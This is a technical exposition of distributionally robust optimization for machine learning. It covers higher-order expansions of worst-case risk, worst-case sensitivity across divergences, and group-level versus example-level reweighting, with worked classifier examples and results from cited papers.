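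Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, worked out what follows the leading term. The paper concerns simulations, such as one that estimates the hundredth customer's waiting time in a queue, and how much their results depend on the assumed distributions. Its simplest case is an expected loss that depends on one random draw. Let $\psi(\beta)=\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\beta\ell}]$. For a small radius, the worst-case risk is $\psi'(\beta)$ at the positive $\beta$ that solves $\beta\psi'(\beta)-\psi(\beta)=\delta$. Let $\kappa_3=\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-R)^3]$ be the third central moment of the loss, which is positive when the high losses lie further from the mean than the low ones. Expanding both expressions in $\beta$ gives

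$$\delta=\tfrac12V\beta^2+\tfrac13\kappa_3\beta^3+\cdots,\qquad R_\delta=R+V\beta+\tfrac12\kappa_3\beta^2+\cdots .$$

Solving the equation on the left for $\beta$ gives $\beta=\sqrt{2\delta/V}-\tfrac{2\kappa_3}{3V^2}\delta+\cdots$. Substituting this into the equation on the right gives

$$R_\delta=R+\sqrt{2\delta V}+\frac{\kappa_3}{3V}\,\delta+O(\delta^{3/2}).$$

*Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) credits Lam with this explicit second-order result for KL and pursues similar expansions for Wasserstein balls.

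The new term is large for classifier A, whose error rates of 5%, 10% and 30% lie $-4$, $+1$ and $+21$ points from the mean of 9%. The third central moment is

$$0.6\times(-4)^3+0.3\times1^3+0.1\times21^3=888,$$

and almost all of it comes from the smallest group. At $\delta=0.5$ the leading term is $\sqrt{2\times0.5\times54}=7.35$ points, which gives a worst-case risk of 16.3%. The skewness term adds $0.5\times888/(3\times54)=2.74$ points and raises the estimate to 19.1%. For the exact value, a search gives $\beta\approx9.33$ with losses written as fractions. The weights on the three groups are then 0.47, 0.76 and 4.89, the mixture is 28.4% / 22.7% / 48.9%, and the worst-case risk is 18.4%.

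| KL radius | Leading term only | With skewness term | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.1 | 12.3% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | 16.3% | 19.1% | 18.4% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 24.9% | 22.9% |
| 2.5 | 25.4% | 39.1% | 30.0% |

The leading term is too low throughout because KL penalizes large weights less than a parabola does. A weight of 4.89 contributes about 3.9 to the average that defines the KL divergence. The parabola that matches KL near $t=1$ would give about 7.6, so the adversary can put more weight on group 3 under KL. The skewness term corrects for this at small radii but overshoots at large ones, where higher-order terms matter.

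The ratio of the skewness term to the leading term is a rough check on whether skewness matters. It equals the skewness coefficient, $\kappa_3/V^{3/2}$, times $\sqrt{\delta/18}$. Classifier A has a skewness of 2.24, so at $\delta=0.5$ the ratio is 0.37. Skewness matters more when errors are rare. If a classifier errs on 1% of examples and the adversary reweights single examples, the skewness is about 9.8. At a KL radius of 0.5, the leading-term approximation gives a worst-case error of 10.9%, while the exact value is 22.2%.

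### Same mean, same variance, different risk

Two models can have the same leading term and still differ in worst-case risk. Classifier C, for example, errs on 3% of group 1 and on 18% of groups 2 and 3. It has the same ordinary risk as A, 9%, and the same variance, 54 squared points. The two classifiers therefore have the same chi-square worst-case risk at every radius up to 1.5, where the simple formula stops being exact for C. Under KL at $\delta=0.5$, C's worst-case risk is 16.2%, more than two points below A's. C's third central moment is only 162 because its errors are spread over 40% of the data, whereas A's are concentrated in 10%. Adding the skewness term makes the estimate for C less accurate here, moving it from 16.3% to 16.8%.

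Similar differences appear across a whole family of divergences. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, count worst-case risk over Cressie–Read balls among the criteria by which people now evaluate machine-learning models. The generators are

$$f_c(t)=\frac{t^c-ct+c-1}{c(c-1)}.$$

Setting $c=2$ gives chi-square with the factor of one half, the limit $c\to1$ gives KL, and the limit $c\to0$ gives $-\log t+t-1$, the divergence behind a statistical method called empirical likelihood. Every member has $f_c''(1)=1$ and so the same leading term, $\sqrt{2\delta V}$. Carrying the expansion one step further for a generator with a continuous third derivative gives a next term of

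$$-\frac{f'''(1)}{3f''(1)^2}\cdot\frac{\kappa_3}{V}\,\delta,\qquad\text{which is}\qquad\frac{(2-c)\,\kappa_3}{3V}\,\delta\quad\text{for }f_c.$$

The term vanishes for chi-square and doubles between KL and the limit $c\to0$. At radius 0.5 on this scale, classifier A's exact worst-case risk is 16.3% for $c=2$, 18.4% for KL and 20.1% for $c\to0$. (For $c=2$, this radius is $\delta=1$ on the chi-square scale used elsewhere here.)

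Lam's expansion also assumes that $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\beta\ell}]$ is finite for $\beta$ near zero. Any bounded loss satisfies this, but a loss with a very heavy tail may not. If the expectation is infinite for every positive $\beta$, the KL worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius. The chi-square worst-case risk is finite whenever the loss has finite variance. In a finite sample every average is finite, but the few largest losses then dominate the KL estimate.

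### Sets that do not give the standard deviation

The standard deviation appears because a smooth generator looks like a parabola near $t=1$. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, extend the idea to sets without that property. Let $g(\delta)$ be the rate at which the excess grows when the radius is small. The *worst-case sensitivity* of a model is

$$\mathcal S=\lim_{\delta\downarrow0}\frac{R_\delta-R}{g(\delta)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad R_\delta=R+g(\delta)\,\mathcal S+o(g(\delta)).$$

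For a small radius $\delta$, the excess of worst-case risk over ordinary risk is approximately $g(\delta)$ times a measure of spread that depends on the losses and the type of set, but not on the radius. If changing every weight in proportion to a small number $s$ produces a divergence proportional to $s^k$, then $g(\delta)=\delta^{1/k}$. Smooth generators have $k=2$. The generator of total variation has a kink at $t=1$, which gives $k=1$, so the excess initially grows in proportion to the radius.

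Some of the other sets use *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR. At level $\alpha$, it is the mean loss on the worst fraction $1-\alpha$ of the data. At $\alpha=0.8$, this is the mean loss on the worst fifth. For classifier A, half of that fifth is group 3 and the rest comes from group 2, so the CVaR is 20%. Equivalently, CVaR is the worst-case risk when no weight may exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$.

The table uses losses in percentage points, and $\delta$ is the parameter in each set's condition on the weights $r$.

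| Ambiguity set | Condition on weights | $g(\delta)$ | Worst-case sensitivity | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | $\mathbb{E}[(r-1)^2]\le\delta$ | $\sqrt\delta$ | Standard deviation (SD) | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| KL | $\mathbb{E}[r\log r]\le\delta$ | $\sqrt\delta$ | $\sqrt2\times$ SD | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\lvert r-1\rvert]\le\delta$ | $\delta$ | Maximum − minimum | 25 | 15 |
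| Cap on weights | $0\le r\le1+\delta$ | $\delta$ | Mean − minimum | 4 | 6 |
| Mixture with CVaR, $\alpha=0.8$ | $1-\delta\le r\le1+4\delta$ | $\delta$ | CVaR − mean | 11 | 9 |
| Mixture with worst loss | $r\ge1-\delta$ | $\delta$ | Maximum − mean | 21 | 9 |
| Symmetric limits | $1-\delta\le r\le1/(1-\delta)$ | $\delta$ | CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ − mean | 4 | 6 |

A and C have the same ordinary risk and the same standard deviation, but which classifier is more fragile depends on the linear measure used. C is less fragile under total variation, the CVaR mixture and the mixture with the worst loss, because A's worst group has such a high loss. A is less fragile under the cap and the symmetric limits, because C's losses fall further below their mean.

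Under total variation, the adversary moves probability $\delta$ from the lowest loss to the highest, so the measure is the range. (Gotoh and colleagues list half the range because they omit the one half from the generator.) Under a cap, the adversary raises every weight to the limit except on the cell with the lowest loss, which supplies the extra weight, so the mean minus the minimum measures only the low-loss side of the distribution. The mixture with CVaR measures the high-loss side, because it keeps a share $1-\delta$ of the original distribution and lets the adversary concentrate the rest on the worst losses. Its excess is exactly $\delta$ times the sensitivity for every $\delta$ up to 1.

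For total variation and the cap, the linear formula holds only until the cell with the lowest loss runs out of probability. With a few large groups, it can hold over a wide range of radii. With 1,000 single examples, all with different losses, the total-variation formula is exact only up to $\delta=0.001$, because the lowest-loss example has a probability of only 0.001. Beyond that, the adversary has to take probability from examples with higher losses, so the excess grows more slowly.

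When the excess is concave and initially linear, it can't rise above the line set by its initial slope. Gotoh and colleagues therefore describe worst-case sensitivity as an upper bound on the average rate of increase. When the excess grows like a square root, the leading term is not always an upper bound. For A under KL at $\delta=0.5$, it gives 16.3%, below the exact 18.4%.

### Why all of these are measures of spread

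Every entry in the table satisfies three conditions that define what Gotoh and colleagues call a *generalized measure of deviation*, a notion they take from earlier work on risk:

1. It is non-negative, and zero only when the loss is constant.
2. Multiplying every loss by a non-negative number multiplies the measure by the same number.
3. Adding a constant to every loss leaves the measure unchanged.

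The proof starts with the excess $T_\delta$. Scaling the losses scales every expected loss, so the excess scales too. Adding a constant raises the ordinary and worst-case risk equally, so the excess does not change. The only condition that needs an argument is that a non-constant loss gives a positive excess. If the loss varies, the adversary can choose weights $1+s(\ell-R)$ with $s$ small enough to keep them positive and within the ball. These weights raise the expected loss by $sV$, which is positive. The argument extends to worst-case sensitivity if $s$ shrinks in proportion to $\delta^{1/k}$. The gain then shrinks no faster than $g(\delta)$, so the limit is still positive.

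Classifier B's group errors deviate from their mean by exactly 0.4 times as much as A's, so conditions 2 and 3 imply that B's excess is 0.4 times A's under every divergence and at every radius. B's ordinary risk is 0.6 points higher, so B becomes the better choice when A's excess passes one point. That happens at a radius of about 0.019 for chi-square, 0.008 for KL and 0.04 for total variation. The variance in the penalty form fails condition 2, since doubling the losses quadruples the variance.

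### Robust in one sense, fragile in another

Each set reduces its own measure of spread, so protecting against one kind of shift can increase exposure to another. Gotoh and colleagues show this with a shop deciding how many items to order. Each item costs 2 and sells for 10, unsold items are worthless, and each unit of unmet demand costs 4. They drew 100 demand figures, each with a 90% chance of coming from a population with a mean of 10 and a 10% chance of coming from one with a mean of 100.

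An order of 24 minimizes the average cost on the sample. Its cost distribution has a long right tail because demand is occasionally far higher than the order. A chi-square ball with $\delta=3.4$ (1.7 in the paper's halved convention) raises the order to 44, which shortens this tail. A cap on the weights with $\delta=0.45$ lowers the order to 18.

The two sets disagree because ordering less lowers the best possible profit but raises the cost when demand is high. The best outcome is to sell exactly what was ordered, at a profit of 8 per item. This is 192 for an order of 24 and 144 for an order of 18, and the lower profit reduces the mean minus the minimum. But if demand is 200, the cost is 512 for an order of 24, 584 for an order of 18 and 272 for an order of 44. The supposedly robust order of 18 has a larger standard deviation than the unprotected one.

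The chi-square order also lowers expected profit, from 13.2 to 3.3. Changing the divergence does not always change the decision. In this problem, KL, total variation and a CVaR mixture produce the same family of orders as chi-square as their radii vary. Gotoh and colleagues attribute this to there being only one number to choose.

In their second example, which has more decision variables, they built portfolios from 30 industry indices, using 1,082 months of returns, to minimize the CVaR of the worst tenth of months. When CVaR is the objective, worst-case sensitivity measures spread within the tail. Total variation and a cap on weights each gave the best trade-off under its own measure of sensitivity. Chi-square came between them on both measures, which makes it a reasonable choice for a modeller who can't say which shift matters most.

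### Choosing the divergence

Gotoh and colleagues advise looking first at the losses of the unprotected model, identifying the part of the distribution that causes concern, and choosing a set whose sensitivity depends on that part. For most safety purposes the concern is high losses. This is a reason to avoid a small cap on weights, because its leading term ignores how the losses above the mean are distributed. The objection weakens as the cap rises. A cap of 2 gives the mean loss on the worst half of the data, which is easy to interpret if the modeller is confident that no group's share will more than double.

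At small radii, the choice among smooth divergences matters little if the radius is adjusted for $f''(1)$. At larger radii, the choice determines how heavily the adversary can concentrate on rare, severe losses. KL allows more concentration than chi-square with a matched radius, so it gives more protection to a small group with a high error rate, but also gives more influence to a few mislabelled examples. Chi-square has a simpler formula and works with heavier-tailed losses. Total variation is risky when applied to single examples, because its leading term depends only on the highest and lowest losses in the sample.

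Worst-case risk can be split in the same way for sets outside the f-divergence family. For a small Wasserstein ball, the sensitivity is the steepest rate at which the loss rises as an example moves. In the inventory problem, this rate is 10 for every order within the range of observed demand, so it doesn't favor one of these orders over another, and the best order stays at 24 for a wide range of radii.

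A modeller can also combine divergences. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study an adversary who changes both the shares of several populations and the distribution within each one. With a smooth divergence for both changes, and separate radii $\varepsilon$ for the shares and $\delta$ for the distributions within populations, the leading terms add:

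$$R+\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{f''(1)}}\;\mathrm{SD}(\text{population means})+\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{f''(1)}}\;\mathbb{E}[\text{SD within a population}].$$

A modeller can use different divergences for the two changes. For example, they could use chi-square for the shares and a CVaR mixture within each population if the shares are likely to drift moderately but the worst cases within a population could become much more common.

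## Reweighting single examples and reweighting groups

In the three-group example, the adversary could change only the groups' shares. At $\delta=0.5$, classifier A had a worst-case error of 14.2% and classifier B had 11.7%, so B looked more robust. If the adversary can reweight every example separately, A's worst-case error is 29.2% and B's is 30.4%, so A looks more robust. The split into ordinary risk and a sensitivity term is exact in both cases. But when examples can be reweighted freely, the sensitivity term depends only on a classifier's error rate, so it can't help anyone choose between classifiers.

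### Error rates under free reweighting

Under the *0-1 loss*, which counts wrong labels, the ordinary risk $R$ is the error rate. A variable that equals 1 with probability $R$ and 0 otherwise has variance $R(1-R)$. The chi-square split therefore becomes

$$R_\delta=\begin{cases}R+\sqrt{\delta R(1-R)} & \text{if } R<\dfrac{1}{1+\delta},\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Aigner-Horev and colleagues derive the same formula in the halved convention. At an error rate of $1/(1+\delta)$, which is two thirds for $\delta=0.5$, the adversary can remove every correctly classified example. Below that rate, the worst-case risk always rises with the error rate. A errs on 9% of examples and B on 9.6%, so A has the lower worst-case risk, whatever the pattern of their errors. For error rates under one half, the sensitivity term also rises with $R$, so making more errors can't reduce a model's sensitivity.

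The same ranking holds for every f-divergence. If the adversary replaces its weights on the misclassified examples with their average, and does the same for the correctly classified examples, the weighted error rate stays the same because every error has the same loss. The divergence can't rise because $f$ is convex. The adversary can therefore do equally well by reweighting only two cells, errors and correct answers, so the size of the error cell determines the worst-case error rate.

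Hu and colleagues state this as their Theorem 1. If a classifier's worst-case risk is below 1, the classifier has a lower worst-case risk than another exactly when it has a lower ordinary risk. If its worst-case risk equals 1, every classifier with the same or a higher error rate also has a worst-case risk of 1. The theorem also holds on a finite sample and doesn't restrict the model, so tuning a model by its example-level worst-case error gives the same choice as tuning it by its error rate.

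Minimizing worst-case error can require more data than minimizing ordinary error, even though both rank classifiers the same way. Aigner-Horev and colleagues worked out how many examples guarantee, with high probability, a worst-case error within $\varepsilon$ of the best available. They found that choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on the sample is close to optimal. When some classifier in the collection makes no errors, ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, while worst-case learning with a fixed chi-square radius needs a number that grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$.

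The increase comes from the square root in the formula, which magnifies rare errors. At $\delta=0.5$, an error rate of 1% becomes a worst-case error of 8%, and keeping the worst case below 1% requires an error rate of about 0.02%. When no classifier is perfect, the number of examples required for chi-square is still proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, as in ordinary learning, but with a factor that grows with the radius. These sample-size results hold up to logarithmic factors.

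Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave open the case of KL, which magnifies error rates much more than chi-square does. At a KL radius of 0.5, an error rate of one in a million becomes a worst-case error rate of about 5%, compared with 0.1% at the matching chi-square radius of 1.

### Training with a surrogate loss

Training algorithms rarely minimize the 0-1 loss, because small changes in a model usually leave that loss unchanged. They instead minimize a *surrogate loss*, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the *margin*, the model's score multiplied by the correct label ($+1$ or $-1$). A surrogate takes many values, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it. Hu and colleagues prove two more theorems for this case.

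Theorem 2 concerns the *Bayes classifier*, which predicts the most likely label for each input and therefore has the lowest possible error rate on the training distribution. A surrogate is *calibrated* if minimizing its expected value over all functions produces this classifier. The logistic loss is calibrated, as are the hinge, exponential and cross-entropy losses. The theorem assumes that

- the learner knows the training distribution and can choose any measurable function as the model;
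- the generator $f$ is differentiable;
- the surrogate is calibrated and treats the classes symmetrically.

Under these assumptions, any model that minimizes the worst-case surrogate risk makes the same predictions as the Bayes classifier wherever the worst-case distribution has nonzero weight. At least one such model matches the Bayes classifier on the whole training distribution, except on a set of probability zero. With KL and a bounded loss, every such model does, because KL weights are never zero.

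The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an image is more likely to show a cat than a dog, but the robust model predicts "dog". That prediction can minimize the reweighted loss only if the adversary has given the dog label more weight than the cat label, by enough to make dog more likely. But the model's loss is lower when the image does show a dog, so the adversary could raise the expected loss by moving a little weight from dog to cat, which would not increase the divergence. The adversary's original weights were therefore not the worst ones.

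Theorem 3 drops the unrealistic assumptions about knowledge and flexibility. It covers finite samples and any model with a single real-valued output, provided the loss is differentiable and the output is subdifferentiable in the model's parameters. For any stationary point of worst-case training, there is a *steeper* loss that makes the same parameters a stationary point of average-loss training. A steeper loss is one whose derivative equals the original derivative times a non-negative factor that never falls as the original loss rises. The adversary's weights can serve as this factor because the weighted gradients sum to zero at a stationary point of worst-case training, and examples with higher losses never get lower weights.

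For KL, the weights are proportional to $e^{\beta\ell}$, so the steeper version of the logistic loss is

$$e^{\beta\log(1+e^{-m})}=(1+e^{-m})^\beta,$$

up to a constant factor. At $\beta=1$ this is the exponential loss plus a constant. For chi-square, when no weight is negative, the steeper loss is

$$\ell+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{V}}\,(\ell-R)^2,$$

with the mean $R$ and variance $V$ of the surrogate fixed at their values for the trained model. In both cases the exact loss depends on the trained model, so the modeller can't write it down beforehand.

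If the original surrogate is convex, calibrated and a function of the margin, the steeper one has the same properties as long as a prediction with zero margin gets positive weight. The weight is always positive for KL. For chi-square with the logistic loss, it is positive whenever the mean loss is below $\log2\approx0.69$, the loss of a model that gives both labels probability one half. The target of worst-case training is then still the best classifier for the training distribution, but the training gives outliers more weight. Hu and colleagues conclude that this does more harm than good in classification.

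The argument does not apply to regression, because the same loss can be used for training and testing. Suppose one model has a squared error of 1 on every example, while another has an error of 0 on 90% of examples and 9 on the rest. The second has the lower mean, 0.9, but a standard deviation of 2.7. At $\delta=0.5$ its worst-case risk is 2.8, compared with 1 for the first, so the ranking reverses. A steeper loss can make a regression model more robust as measured by the test loss, but Hu and colleagues warn that it also makes the model very sensitive to outliers.

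Even in regression, worst-case training may choose the same parameters as ordinary training. Duchi and Namkoong consider a linear model that has the right form for the data, with symmetric, single-peaked noise. For any threshold, the true parameters make errors above it least likely, so they minimize both the ordinary and the worst-case risk. Worst-case training chooses different parameters only when improving the fit on some examples worsens it on others.

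### Hidden groups and limited models

Such conflicts are also common in classification, and they are the best reply to Theorems 2 and 3. A fully flexible function can give the best answer for each input separately, but a linear classifier can't, and the choice of surrogate affects where it makes errors. Theorem 3 allows limited models, but it only shows that worst-case training is equivalent to training with a steeper loss. That loss may produce a different classifier, with fewer errors in a small group to which average-loss training gives little weight.

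Duchi and Namkoong first illustrate the idea with two regression problems. In the simpler one, the data come from several populations with different means, and the task is to choose one point that is close to the data in squared distance. The training objective is the mean loss on the worst fraction of the data (the CVaR defined earlier), which doesn't use population labels. As that fraction shrinks to zero, the chosen point approaches the one that minimizes the highest expected loss across the populations.

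Suppose that 90% of the data lie around 0 and 10% around 10, with the same noise in both. Average-loss training chooses 1. The largest losses come almost entirely from the smaller population, so focusing on them moves the answer from 1 toward the midpoint, 5, which it reaches in the limit.

In one classification experiment, Duchi and Namkoong took 60,000 handwritten training digits and replaced up to 10% of them with typed digits. They trained a linear classifier on features from a neural network, without marking which digits were typed. Worst-case training used a chi-square radius of $\delta=100$, or $\rho=50$ in their convention. The table gives error rates on typed test digits, with average-loss training before the arrow and worst-case training after it.

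| Typed share of training data | All typed digits | Digit 9 | Digit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4% → 16.8% | 30.1% → 26.0% | 35.6% → 38.4% |
| 0.17% | 11.1% → 9.5% | 19.0% → 10.8% | 19.7% → 12.8% |
| 1% | 6.0% → 5.2% | 10.7% → 5.8% | 8.0% → 8.0% |
| 10% | 2.1% → 0.6% | 3.4% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.4% |

Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Yet at this radius, the formula for the 0-1 loss gives a worst-case error of 100% for any classifier that errs on more than about 1% of the data. Worst-case training can therefore help a hidden group even when its bound on error rates is uninformative.

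A second experiment, on 120 dog breeds, is harder to interpret. Accuracy here means that the correct breed was among the classifier's five highest-scoring answers. Worst-case training raised accuracy from 3% to 17% on the hardest breed, but also from 28% to 38% overall. Giving hard breeds more weight would not by itself be expected to raise overall accuracy. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the robust objective also reduced overfitting.

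These results show that free reweighting can help in classification, but they don't guarantee that it will. Free reweighting helps a hidden group if that group's examples have high losses and a feasible change to the model would reduce them. If the high losses come instead from wrong labels or from cases that no available model can predict, the extra weight is wasted.

### Letting only group shares move

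Hu and colleagues respond to their own theorems with the group-level adversary introduced earlier, which can change only the groups' shares. Let $p_s$ be the share of group $s$ and $R_s$ its risk. Applying the chi-square derivation with groups as the cells gives

$$R_\delta^{\text{group}}=\underbrace{R}_{\text{ordinary risk}}+\sqrt\delta\ \underbrace{\sqrt{\sum_s p_s(R_s-R)^2}}_{\text{sensitivity}},$$

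which is exact as long as no group's weight is negative. The labels under the braces are theirs. The sensitivity is high when a classifier does very badly on a few groups, and zero when its error rate is the same in all of them.

A standard decomposition of the variance explains why this restriction matters. With the 0-1 loss, the variance that a free adversary exploits has two parts:

$$R(1-R)=\underbrace{\sum_s p_sR_s(1-R_s)}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_s p_s(R_s-R)^2}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

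For classifier A, the total variance is 819 squared percentage points, with 765 within groups and 54 between them. For B, the total is 868, with less than 9 between groups. The free adversary mostly picks out individual errors inside each group, so the large difference between A and B in their treatment of groups barely affects the total. The group-level adversary can use only the variance between groups. Two classifiers with the same error rate can differ in that variance, so Theorem 1 no longer applies. Hu and colleagues propose the group-level worst-case error as a measure of robustness for classifiers.

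### The training step

To train a model this way, the algorithm repeats three operations:

1. Compute the mean surrogate loss $\hat R_s$ of each group under the current model.
2. Find the adversary's group weights $w_s$.
3. Update the model along the weighted gradient $\sum_s p_sw_s\nabla\hat R_s$.

The third operation treats the weights as constants even though they depend on the model. Danskin's theorem justifies this because, when the maximizing weights are unique, the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient of the objective with the weights held fixed at those values.

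For chi-square, the second operation applies the closed-form weight formula derived earlier, with the group losses $\hat R_s$ in place of the cell losses. Hu and colleagues ignore the requirement that weights be non-negative, because the formula often satisfies it when the radius is small. At a larger radius, the algorithm has to drop groups with negative weights and recalculate. For KL, the weights are proportional to $e^{\beta\hat R_s}$, and a binary search finds the $\beta$ at which the divergence equals the radius. Either calculation takes negligible time compared with computing the examples' losses and gradients.

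Each group influences the update in proportion to its share of the worst mixture, not its share of the data.

Hu and colleagues also prove that, for linear models and under further conditions, the trained model approaches the best one at a rate of $N^{-1/4}$ in the number of examples $N$. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of $N^{-1/2}$. They expect that a proof for a specific divergence could recover the usual rate.

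### The 2018 experiments

Hu and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on eight datasets, using linear models with the cross-entropy loss. The smallest dataset, Blood, has 748 examples, and the largest, MNIST, has 70,000. They compared average-loss training, reweighting single examples and reweighting groups, with a KL radius of 0.5 for both training and evaluation. In the main test, the groups were the classes. The table gives error rates in percent on held-out data, averaged over 50 random splits.

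| Dataset | Ordinary: average-loss | Ordinary: free | Ordinary: group | Group worst case: average-loss | Group worst case: free | Group worst case: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Fourclass | 24.0 | 25.7 | 27.2 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| Phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 28.9 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
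| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

Group reweighting lowered the group-level worst case on seven of the eight datasets. The trade-off was good on Adult, where the worst case fell by 11.3 points and ordinary error rose by 3.4. On Phishing, ordinary error did not rise. On Blood, the worst case fell by 25.6 points, but ordinary error rose by 11 points, or about half. On 20 Newsgroups and MNIST, ordinary error rose by more than the worst case fell. On Satimage, ordinary error rose by 7 points and the worst case did not improve. Hu and colleagues write that lowering sensitivity slightly increases ordinary risk, but several of these increases are more than slight.

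The Satimage result reflects the difference between the surrogate loss and the error rate. Group reweighting slightly lowered the worst-case surrogate loss, from 1.41 to 1.38, but did not reduce the worst-case error. With a chi-square radius of 0.5, the worst-case error on Satimage fell from 33.7% to 32.0%, while ordinary error rose from 25.1% to 28.1%. These results don't cleanly compare the two divergences, because a KL radius of 0.5 corresponds to a chi-square radius of about 1.

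In a further test on four of the datasets, Hu and colleagues merged the original classes into broader ones and used the originals as groups. On Satimage, worst-case error now fell from 62.1% to 50.5%, while ordinary error rose from 36.4% to 40.7%. On Letter, worst-case error fell from 52.1% to 43.0%, but ordinary error almost doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%.

Free reweighting did badly. Its group-level worst case was lower than that of average-loss training only on Blood and Letter in the main test, and was higher on all four datasets in the further test. On Blood, it cut the example-level worst-case surrogate loss from 1.04 to 0.69, but the ordinary surrogate loss was also 0.69. This is $\log2$, the loss from giving both labels a probability of one half, so the model had probably become robust by predicting probabilities close to that. Its predicted labels would then depend on very small differences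 in score, which is consistent with the large variation in its error between splits.

Noise probably explains the contrast with the typed digits. The digit classifiers were already almost perfect on most of the data, so a high loss was a good sign that an example belonged to a neglected group. On Blood, even a classifier trained on average loss misclassifies more than a fifth of examples, and the labels of many of these may be unpredictable from the four features. Both sets of experiments used linear classifiers, and networks that can fit every training example raise a separate problem.

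### Worst-group training and penalties on variance

At a large enough radius, the group-level worst-case risk levels off at the risk of the worst group, as it did for classifier A. The objective is then

$$\max_s R_s(\theta).$$

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) attributes this method, often called group distributionally robust optimization, to Sagawa and colleagues (2019). It needs no radius, but it ignores each group's share of the data. If a group with 1% of the data has the highest risk, it has as much influence as a group with 60% would, even though a small group's risk is harder to estimate. The method suits a modeller who thinks any one group could make up all the future data, while a finite radius is a better fit for a moderate expected change in the mix.

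Neither method prepares a model for shifts beyond mixtures of the known groups. Krueger and colleagues try to do so by letting some of the weights be negative. They call the groups *environments*, meaning data from different sources or conditions, and minimize

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\ \sum_{e=1}^{k}\lambda_eR_e=(1-k\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{k}R_e,$$

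where $k$ is the number of environments. If $\lambda_{\min}=0$, this is worst-group training. A negative value extends the differences between the environments further in the same direction.

Suppose a digit's colour matches its label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. A classifier that uses only colour errs on 10% and 20% of examples, and one that uses only shape errs on 25% in both. Worst-group training selects the colour classifier, because 20% is less than 25%. But if colour matches the label only 10% of the time in later use, the colour classifier errs on 90% of examples while the shape classifier still errs on 25%. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the objective is $3\times20-30=30$ for colour and 25 for shape, so minimizing it selects the shape classifier.

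Krueger and colleagues report the same pattern on real images of coloured digits. The penalty that gave the lowest worst-case risk across the training environments was too weak to make the model ignore colour. A stronger penalty raised the training risks but gave more consistent results when the link between colour and label changed.

Their simpler variant, V-REx, adds a multiple of the variance of the environments' risks to the training loss. It closely resembles the group-level split but uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, so the right multiplier depends on the scale of the loss. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) modify the regularizer slightly to give it a stronger theoretical justification, and use the theory to suggest how to tune its weight.

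These penalties deliberately use a property that was a defect earlier. Beyond the radius at which the split is exact, the sum $R+\sqrt{\delta V}$ can improve when a model gets worse on its best group. With two equally large environments, the colour classifier has a mean error of 15% and a standard deviation of 5 points, so the sum is lower for the shape classifier once $\delta$ exceeds 4. The true worst-case risk is always lower for the colour classifier, because no mixture of the two environments raises its error above 20%. Negative weights therefore suit a modeller who expects the differences between environments to grow, but not one who wants protection only against new mixtures.

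But equal risks aren't always a sensible goal. If one hospital's scanner produces blurrier images, even the best possible model will make more errors there. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such noise from a poor fit, so it can force a model to make equally bad predictions everywhere. Group reweighting also gives extra weight to an unavoidably hard group, which may reduce accuracy elsewhere for little gain. Unlike these penalties, though, it never rewards a change that only raises losses.

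### Missing or wrong groups

The group-level result is only as good as the user's grouping. Each group should contain examples whose shares of the data will rise and fall together.

For the two classifiers in the running example, different groupings of the same errors give very different answers at $\delta=0.5$:

| Groups available to the adversary | Worst-case error of A | Worst-case error of B |
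|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Groups 1 and 3 merged | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| Groups 2 and 3 merged | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| All three groups | 14.2% | 11.7% |
| Every example separate | 29.2% | 30.4% |

Merging groups can only lower the worst-case risk, because it hides differences between them. Merging groups 2 and 3 hides some of A's weakness but still shows that B is more robust. Merging groups 1 and 3 combines A's best and worst results, which hides almost all of its weakness and makes A look like the better choice.

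Splitting the data too finely causes the opposite mistake. In a small group, the measured error rate varies by chance even if the classifier treats all groups alike. Suppose an analyst randomly divides 1,000 test examples into 100 groups of ten, and the classifier's error rate is 9%. The group error rates then have a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the estimated worst-case error at $\delta=0.5$ is about 15%. This is higher than A's, even though the groups differ only by chance.

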